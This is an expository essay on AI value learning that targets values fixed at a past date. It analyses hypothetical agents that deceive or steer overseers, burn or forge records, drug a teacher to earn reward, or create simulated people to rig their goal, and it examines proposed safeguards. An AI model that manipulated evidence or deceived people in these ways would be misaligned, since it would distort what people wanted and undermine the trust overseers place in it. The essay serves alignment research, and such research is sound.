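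They also simulated a user choosing one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The user saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second number for some of them and could hide products. When the assistant had seen none of the second numbers, hiding products only made the result worse. The more of them it had seen, the more products were worth hiding. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. An agent that summarises ten thousand letters for an overseer could be in a similar position, because it knows much more than he does and he may misjudge what it shows him.

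Most of these results concern optimal play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in their repeated version of the game, guaranteeing more than about 63% of what the best pair of policies would achieve is computationally intractable. Real assistants may therefore interfere less than would be optimal, or interfere when they shouldn't.

An assistant with goals of its own has more to hide, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that training on people's ratings can encourage it to deceive them. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much people can still learn from such an AI. In their model, a human guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to be right as often as possible. The AI knows all the answers but wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible.

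They prove that when the AI pursues its own goal optimally, the human can expect at most 1.5 times as many correct guesses as she would make without the AI. In an example with six questions, the ratio reaches 39/31, or about 1.26. If the answers are independent, the human gains nothing. An overseer who asked a misaligned agent about many unrelated details of past people's values might therefore do no better than by guessing.

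### People who cared how posterity saw them

An agent's goal can also give it a reason to tamper, even if the agent learned that goal properly. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman describes a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this reward function a probability of 1 after every history. No policy can change that probability, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

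The process is also uninfluenceable, as is any process that never learns. Holtman thought this line of mathematics was probably a dead end without further constraints, such as a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He also suggested looking for useful constraints on the environment, which in an archive might be a lock on the drawer, before changing how the agent learns.

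Holtman's example shows that an uninfluenceable learning process can leave people open to manipulation. The theorems only concern whether the agent can steer its learning, and an agent that knows its goal is to produce smiles has no learning to steer, so the example does not contradict them.

Fixing the target in the past doesn't solve this problem, because people in the past could have wanted things that depend on the present. If the people of 1950 simply wanted their grandchildren to smile, the agent has a reason to drug the grandchildren.

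Past people may also have cared about how others would remember them, which would make the records part of what they valued as well as evidence of it. Suppose they wanted later generations to think well of them, and an unflattering letter lowers utility by 2 under either goal for as long as anyone can find it. The agent will read the letter and then burn it. If it could not read the letter without making it public, it would burn it unread, because the loss of 2 is more than the 1.3 it would gain from reading. It might also forge a flattering letter. Full Bayesian updating would keep the agent from believing its own forgery, but the letter could still mislead later readers.

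Whether tampering serves the past people depends on what they wanted. A flattering forgery benefits someone who only wanted to be admired, but not someone who wanted to be admired for what they really did. Either person could have written a letter asking posterity to think kindly of them. An agent that is unsure which kind of person it is serving has a reason to wait before burning a letter, because it can burn the letter later but can't undo the burning.

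A fixed reward function can even reproduce rigging exactly, as it did for the child who simply liked hearing its mother say "banker". In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong combines the two goals from the cake-or-death story into one:

R = I(cake) × R(cake) + I(death) × R(death)

Here I(cake) is 1 if the human says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and I(death) is defined similarly. An agent that is certain of this combined reward function has nothing left to learn, but it will still try to make the human say "death" if death is easier to provide.

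People in the past could have had a value of this form. Suppose the people of 1950 wanted their town to follow its charter, whatever the charter says at the time. The charter is equally likely to name E or H, so following it as it stands is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. If the agent can replace it with one that names E, and loses 1 by doing so, it gets 10 - 1 = 9. The agent has understood the wish correctly, but the wish was badly stated because nobody specified that only the town's voters could change the charter.

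Designers can't simply ban combined rewards, because ordinary wants often have the same form. In Armstrong's example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. One can write this as a single goal or as two goals with a switch between them, and an agent would behave the same way with either version.

Armstrong also imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to persuade this person to try strawberries, but not to force heroin on someone who would then come to want it. He argues that the AI can tell these cases apart only if its assumptions include people's own judgments about the difference. An agent serving past people would similarly need to know which ways of changing a charter or a reputation they would have accepted.

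Designers can check for this problem by keeping the past people's values fixed and imagining a different document in the drawer. If the same outcome then gets a different score, the agent may have a reason to rewrite the document. This doesn't prove that the reward function is wrong, since some people did want their town to follow its charter.

### When a choice is evidence about the past

The agent's own choice might also be evidence of what people wanted at the reference date. Suppose its target is what its makers valued last January. Those values may also have affected the habits they gave it.

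Philosophers study this kind of connection using the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to do it, knowing that it would be a sign of having the lesion.

Evidential decision theory evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on the person performing it, so it advises against smoking. Causal decision theory holds fixed the probabilities of facts that the act cannot affect, so it recommends smoking. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prefer a version in which a parasite makes people fond of cats, because real cigarettes do cause cancer. An evidential agent refuses to stroke a kitten because doing so would be evidence that it has the parasite.

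In the archive, suppose that makers who wanted E were more likely to build agents that burn catalogues. The catalogue contains no information about the goal, and burning it costs 1. The probability of E is 0.7 given that the agent burns it and 0.3 given that it doesn't. The agent considers both acts equally likely beforehand, so the overall probability of E is 0.5. Pursuing E is the best plan in every case:

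| Theory | Burn the catalogue | Leave it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Causal | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The evidential agent burns the catalogue, although this cannot change what its makers wanted. If they wanted E, burning the catalogue gives a reward of 9 instead of 10, and if they wanted H, it gives −1 instead of 0. The agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues proved that this could not happen with an unriggable process.

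The proof doesn't apply here because Armstrong and colleagues assume that actions are no evidence about the environment. In their formalism, the probability of a history has two factors:

P(h | π, μ) = P(h | μ) × Π P(aᵢ | earlier history, π)

The first factor is the probability of the observations in environment μ, taking the actions as given. The second is the probability that policy π chooses those actions, which is the same in every environment and so cancels out in Bayes' rule. An agent that follows the formalism would keep its probability for E at 0.5 whether or not it burned the catalogue, and would leave the catalogue alone.

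Everitt and colleagues call such a model dualistic because it separates the agent from its environment. That separation is accurate for a program that plays chess, but a real agent is part of the world, and whatever shaped the world may also have shaped the agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a hidden state that can influence both the agent's actions and what it observes.

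The evidential agent prefers the act that would be better news, but it satisfies conservation of expected evidence. Its two possible posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3, weighted by how likely it considers each act, still average 0.5.

That preference looks foolish in the archive, but it does well in Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already acted. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and agents that follow it usually end up with the million. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3%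 favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues want the agent to take one box and also to stroke the kitten, so they accept neither theory as the final answer.

The past people in an archive could also have predicted what the agent would do. Suppose they left a second letter in a vault only if they expected the agent not to forge the first one. Forging would then be evidence that the vault has no letter in it, so an evidential agent that wants the second letter has a reason not to forge. A causal agent doesn't have this reason, because nothing it does now can affect what is in the vault.

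Evidential agents can also avoid information. An evidential agent would refuse a free look inside the closed box before choosing, because once it knew the contents, it would take both boxes. This is another exception to Good's theorem. An evidential agent might also treat its own plans as evidence. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. One kind of evidential agent notices that it would not stroke a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and doesn't see the doctor.

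### The tickle defence

Some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that a thoughtful agent would not burn the catalogue. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains their argument, called the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people feel an urge to smoke, someone who notices the urge learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

Suppose the agent in the archive can examine its own motives and finds an urge to burn the catalogue. This urge raises the probability of E to 0.7, whether or not the agent acts on it. Burning the catalogue is then worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 7. If the agent finds no such urge, the probability of E is 0.3, so burning is worth 2 and leaving it alone is worth 3. In both cases the agent leaves the catalogue alone, as causal decision theory recommends.

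Some common causes produce no noticeable urge, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that they must still affect a rational agent's choice through its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows them, its choice provides no further evidence about the cause. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, gave a similar argument based on what an agent believes at the end of its deliberation.

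Critics have questioned whether people know their own minds this well, and Huttegger notes that Eells and Jeffrey left it unclear how deliberation works. Brian Skyrms showed that an agent may never make up its mind if it gradually becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, and if its choice provides less evidence the more certain it becomes of what it will do.

The same thing could happen with the catalogue. While the agent is undecided, burning the catalogue raises the probability of E by 0.4. This increase is worth 4, and burning the catalogue loses the agent only 1, so the agent leans towards burning it. As the agent becomes surer that it will burn the catalogue, the increase shrinks. At 0.1, the gain equals the loss, and the agent gets stuck, nearly sure that it will burn the catalogue but never quite settling on it.

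Huttegger replies that Skyrms was wrong to assume that the evidence disappears only when the agent becomes certain of its choice. If the evidence instead fades as the agent learns about its own inclinations, an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger calls this reconciliation of evidential and causal decision theory modest. The two theories can still conflict when an agent expects to carry out its decisions imperfectly. An AI that suspects its training gave it habits it cannot override may be in this position, so the tickle defence is a weak safeguard for an archive.

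Designers may not get to choose their agent's decision theory directly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that learn by trial and error, like the Q-learning agents in the grid. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best available given that it follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only always taking both boxes meets this condition. That policy earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10. In some other problems, the agent never settles on a policy.

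An agent that learned this way would probably leave the catalogue alone. The random actions it takes while exploring don't indicate what its makers wanted, so it would learn only that burning the catalogue carries a penalty of 1.

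## Which past people, and which facts about them

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process tracks whatever the value map specifies. To write that map, designers must define which people they mean and which facts about those people count as their values. The archive example does not yet define either.

Suppose the designers point to a recording in the archive and tell the agent to serve whoever made it. The agent uses full Bayesian updating, so it would gain nothing by forging a letter. Instead, it builds nine simulated people who want goal E and has each of them make an identical recording. Ten people now fit the description. If the definition gives them equal weight, E gets 90% of the weight from the simulated people and an average of 5% from the original person. The agent then estimates that pursuing E is worth 9.5, compared with 6.3 for reading the letter honestly, but pursuing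 E is worth an average of only 5 to the original person.

Most of the people who made such a recording really do want E, so the agent isn't deceiving itself. A forged letter changes only the evidence about a fact, whereas these copies change the fact itself. The learning process is therefore riggable even though the agent updates correctly.

### Three ways to locate a past person

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way of working out its goal instead of the goal itself. In an early proposal, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to specify such a procedure precisely. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain, placed in an imaginary environment where the person can reflect for centuries. The AI's goal is the utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, that the person settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading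 Problem* (2023) compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The definition is precise, although nobody could carry out the calculation, and an agent can try to estimate the answer but can't change it.

The designers still have to connect the model to a real person. They might record the person's brain and behaviour, and define the model as the simplest program that would have produced those recordings. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned about definitions that rely on simplicity. The simplest program might describe a whole universe that contains the person, without separating the person from everything else. Or it might describe a person inside a simulation, whose operator could control what the person sees and therefore says. Christiano claimed only that his 2012 proposal was the first precise goal he knew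 of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he did not consider it an adequate solution.

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, at the research group Orthogonal, developed a proposal called question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which points to a computer file. A person reads a question from the file and later stores an answer. The AI must work out what the answer would have been if the file had held a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI cannot change the real question or answer, because both predate it.

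The difficult part is to identify this file mathematically. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, consider every possible universe and, within each one, pairs of programs. The first program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with different contents in the file. Complicated or slow programs get less weight. Two large collections of data act as landmarks, one from before the question and one from between the question and the AI's launch. These would probably include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.

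Leake and Persson expect that adversaries might plant copies of the file, so for each pair of programs they keep only the matches closest in time to the point where the search starts. They also require each answer to carry a signature, a long string that the designers can compute but the AI cannot. For example, computing it might require a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary computers.

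The time rule protects the original file only against copies that the same pair of programs can read. An adversary could store its copy in a format that simpler programs can read. In the usual measure of simplicity, each bit removed from a program doubles its weight, so removing 20 bits multiplies the weight by about a million. Leake and Persson also reduce the weight of distant moments, but only by roughly the square of the distance, so the same 20 bits could offset placing the copy a thousand times further away. They considered also locating the AI's code or chosen action, to tie the definition more tightly to the right place, but doubted that this would prevent the failures that worried them.

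In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the AI looks for people who helped bring it about, rather than using a file. A precursor is someone who could have prevented the AI from existing. Among the precursors, the AI looks for its user, the person in closest causal contact with it. The user sees nearly everything the AI displays, and their actions strongly affect what it observes. The AI then infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed. If the AI later alters the user's brain, the altered person is not a precursor, so the goal stays the same.

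Kosoy's main worry about false matches is that the AI may come to believe it lives in a simulation, because a simulated world can have a simpler description than ours. In one version of PreDCA, the AI rejects any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a precursor is probably running a simulation. In a later version, the AI counts everyone above a certain closeness as a user and rejects hypotheses with no user or more than one.

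Kosoy also conjectured a theorem that would make these filters unnecessary. If two agents share a universe and can each see what the other sees, they should reach compatible beliefs, so the AI could not come to believe in a world without its real user. But the theorem may need to assume that the AI and the user already have similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular.

### First match, causal ancestry and date

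Each proposal suggests a safeguard for a target in the past. One safeguard is to choose the earliest match. The agent made its nine simulated people after the original recording, so this rule would exclude them. The probability of E would go back to 0.5, and the agent would gain nothing by making them.

However, the first match may be the wrong person if the description is loose. A name and a village, for example, could pick out a namesake who died in 1910. If the description is very strict and the tape has deteriorated too much to fit it, the first match may be a clean copy that somebody made later.

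Causal ancestry also excludes anyone the agent creates. This requirement works well for a user at the keyboard when the agent starts, but less well for the people of 1950, because the agent might have existed in exactly the same form whatever the residents of one small town had done. In that case, they would not be its precursors, and PreDCA would probably pick out its operator instead. Designers could look for whoever caused the records to exist, but that would also include someone who forged a letter in 1951.

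An explicit date avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the people to have influenced the agent. "The adults who lived in this town on 1 January 1950" excludes the simulated people and includes residents who had nothing to do with computers. The date has to apply to the people, not to a file's label, since the agent can label any file "1950". QACI's two landmarks date the question without a calendar, by placing it between two events.

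A date alone does not specify which of the people alive that day the agent should learn about. If the designers also use a recording to identify them, somebody who expected the agent could have prepared a false one before the date. Specifying the people directly as the residents of a particular town is safer, although the agent may then struggle to find out who lived there.

| Guard | Copies the agent makes | A false recording made before the date | A simulated past |
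| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest match | Excluded | Excluded only if the original is older | Not excluded |
| Causal ancestry of the agent | Excluded | The forger counts only if they influenced the agent's existence | Not excluded, but the simulator is also an ancestor |
| Explicit date | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

None of the guards deals with a simulated past on its own. If the agent lives in a simulation, simulated people made the first recording, on the right date by the simulation's calendar, and may also have influenced the agent's creation. Suppose the agent suspects that it is in a simulation whose builder gave everyone a preference for E, with letters as accurate as before. If it considers this more than about 57% likely, it pursues E even after reading an H letter. If the world is actually real, people then get 5 instead of 6.3, because the letter no longer affects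 what the agent does.

This can happen without the agent building anything, but an evidential agent, which treats its own choices as evidence, might contribute to it. If it planned to run 99 simulations of its own past, each containing an agent like itself, it might take the plan as evidence that it was already in one. A causal agent would not have this motive to build simulations, because nothing it builds later can affect which world it is in now. PreDCA rejects the suspicious hypotheses outright. This protects the real people, but an agent that really was in a simulation would have to believe something false.

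### What the votes leave open

Once the agent has found the right people, it still has to work out what they wanted. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this to the philosopher David Hume's point that statements about what is do not establish what ought to be. A bridging law has to fill this gap. Armstrong suggests that variables like "people prefer cake" arguably do not exist. But he thinks he differs from moral realists, who believe in moral facts, mainly in emphasis. He stresses that we need to make assumptions before we can work out preferences, while they stress that the right assumptions are obvious.

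In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a person as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. A perfect planner always chooses the best action, and a worse one makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot show which reward function a person has.

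Suppose the town in the archive held ten annual meetings and voted for E at every one. At least three accounts fit:

| How people chose | What they wanted | Predicted votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They picked the best option | E | E every year |
| They picked the worst option | H | E every year |
| They followed habit | Neither | E every year |

All three accounts predict the same votes, so the votes cannot change their relative probabilities. If the designers initially gave the first account a probability of 90%, that probability would still be 90% after ten thousand meetings.

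The second account's strangeness is not enough to reject it, because a strange account can still be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this by starting with a program that describes a sensible planner and reward function, which together determine everything the person would do. With a short addition, the program can describe a perfect planner whose reward function gives a point for doing exactly that. This second account treats every mistake as something the person wanted, and it is at most slightly longer than the first. Its shortest version may even be simpler than the first account, because it does not have to record which actions were mistakes.

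PreDCA gets around the theorem by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The AI favours utility functions that are simple and that few other courses of action would have satisfied as well as what the person did. For example, if somebody took an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket, the AI would conclude that the person wanted red things, not those four items in that order. In the town, this rule would favour E over H.

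But the rule may fail when there is a lot of behaviour to explain. A complete description of a brain has a fixed length, while each new choice gives a utility function more to explain. After enough choices, "do exactly what this brain would do" could score better than any ordinary goal that left a few choices unexplained. The AI would then have learned a person's behaviour without separating their aims from their mistakes.

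Another response is to look inside the brain. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimate of how much reward to expect. If the voters' brains gave E a high value, the second account in the table would be wrong. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* looks for a decision algorithm with the same structure as the brain's causal processes. The algorithm also has to compress the person's behaviour well and interpret the person as charitably as possible.

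These rules exclude interpretations that behaviour alone allows, but charity is one more assumption of the kind Armstrong meant. The second proposal also assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brains involved. The agent will have votes and letters from the people of 1950, but no causal model of their brains.

In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant defends the idea of a true utility function without claiming that people have one in their heads. They argue that one could, in principle, rank every possible course of action, choose the best, and find a utility function that recommends it. Another participant objects that "best" already assumes the judgment the method was supposed to explain. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* sets a lower standard. It accepts an account of someone's values if following it wouldn't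 be disastrous by their current values, and if their strong values have a strong influence unless their other values oppose them. For a past person, "current" would mean on the reference date.

This lower standard is probably the right one for an archive. Historians don't need a proof to reject the idea that a town always voted for what it hated, and neither do designers. But the theorem shows that designers can't leave that decision to the evidence.

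Even a perfect brain scan would leave the designers with choices to make. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, so the designers might leave it out of Christiano's brain model. But the capacity for hunger may also help people sympathise with others. The designers would also have to choose whose brain to model and how long the model should reflect. These choices could change the result even if everyone agreed on the date.

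### Values that may not exist yet

The people of 1950 certainly wanted some things on the reference date, such as a pleasant evening or control over their own machines. These are narrow values, in the terms used in the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a version of Armstrong's post on the subject. Ambitious values concern how the universe should be in the long run, and one commenter argues that these are the ones people construct by reflecting.

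On this view, the brain's algorithm causes people's behaviour now, and it would produce ambitious values if they reflected. But values that appear only after reflection cannot have caused what people did earlier. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's values from their behaviour, assumes that the values came before the behaviour. The commenter thinks the method may work for narrow values but not for ambitious ones.

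A second commenter thinks the values are already implicit in the brain's algorithm. This commenter accepts that the same algorithm can be interpreted in different ways, but expects some form of Occam's razor to select the more natural interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result counts against this expectation if the razor is applied only to behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether a richer description of the brain would help. According to the first commenter, people would care how reflection turns out even if it creates their ambitious values, because caring about the process is itself a narrow value, which they can have before they know where it will lead.

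If the values are already implicit on the reference date, reflection would only make them explicit, and a complete description of the people on that day, with a rule for interpreting it, would be enough. If values arise through reflection, the date fixes who starts reflecting but not what they hear as they reflect. *What is ambitious value learning?* includes a suggestion to treat all of a person's experiences up to now as part of the person, and to study how that person would develop from there. The reference date does the same for someone in the past. But one participant notes that a person might form different goals depending on which of two convincing arguments they hear.

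Suppose a resident of the town would settle on E if they heard argument A first, and on H if they heard argument B first. If the agent can choose the order in its model, it will start with A and value its plan at 10. The process is then riggable even though the resident and the date are fixed. The designers can prevent this by choosing the order before launch or by giving both orders equal weight. With equal weight, the goal is a half-and-half mixture of E and H, and pursuing E is worth 5.

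Another participant hopes that the order of arguments rarely makes an important value disappear, as long as nobody is trying to push the person towards a particular answer. If that is right, the disagreement matters less, because reflection from the same starting point would lead to nearly the same values. The agent could try many orders in its model and check whether the results converge. If they don't, the designers have to choose between the results, since fixing the date doesn't determine which one to use.

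They could instead limit the target to narrow values, which depend less on the details of an imagined situation. But the first commenter points out that an agent much smarter than the people it serves may find their narrow values incoherent, and that nobody has a very good account of how it should then pursue them. Many such values would also be out of date, such as a shopkeeper's wish for a warm shop in the winter of 1950.

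*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. A target limited to the narrow values held on one day leaves no room for legitimate change. Including reflection in the target makes room for it, but requires the designers to say in advance which changes are legitimate.

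The first commenter also questions whether the agent needs to go through values at all. If the designers trust a process of reflection to produce long-range values, they could ask it directly what the agent should do. QACI works somewhat like this, because its past person would return scores for the AI's actions instead of a utility function for the whole future. Even with this approach, the designers have to choose the question and the agent has to predict the answer.

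### When the traces run out

A good definition of the target doesn't guarantee that enough evidence survives. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel have studied this problem in evolutionary biology. They model history as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before it. In such a process, the information the present carries about a given past moment never increases over time and usually shrinks. They show that some evolutionary processes destroy this information faster than others.

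Suppose the letter in the archive survives only as a copy of a copy. The original was 90% accurate, and each copyist has a 5% chance of swapping E and H. After n copies, the accuracy is:

1/2 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

After five copies, the letter is about 74% accurate, and reading it is worth about 0.15. After six, its accuracy is just below the 71.4% needed to make the agent pursue H, so reading it is worth nothing, even though it still contains some information.

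Separate lines of copying can preserve more information than a single line. Sober and Steel also examine how the branching of evolutionary trees affects what we can learn about the past from the present. Suppose three people wrote independent letters and each letter reached the archive through six copyists of its own. No letter alone would change the agent's plan, but if all three name H, the probability that the people wanted H is about 94%. Having all three letters is worth about 0.6. Three copies of the same letter would be worth less, because any mistake in the original would appear in all of them.

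PreDCA raises a related question about erased and fabricated evidence. One answer is that a capable AI would reconstruct the past from everything it can observe, including the traces that tampering leaves behind, while a less capable AI might fail but would also be less dangerous. The first part holds only while enough traces remain, because greater intelligence helps an agent use the information in its observations but cannot supply information they don't contain. An AI could be very good at predicting the future and still be unable to learn what a town wanted before a fire destroyed every record and killed every witness.

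If no surviving evidence bears on the question, the posterior equals the prior. In the archive example, the agent then pursues E if its designers gave E a prior above 2/7 (about 29%), and H otherwise. Two designers who set this prior at 25% and 30% would give their agents opposite goals. Neither agent could steer its learning or discover that its designer had guessed wrong.

If neighbouring towns kept better records, designers can base the prior on what people there wanted, but this helps only to the extent that the towns were alike. It also matters which residents left no letters or recordings, because a definition that starts from such records excludes them. Naming the town and the date instead includes these residents, but the agent then has to infer their values from neighbours who did leave records.
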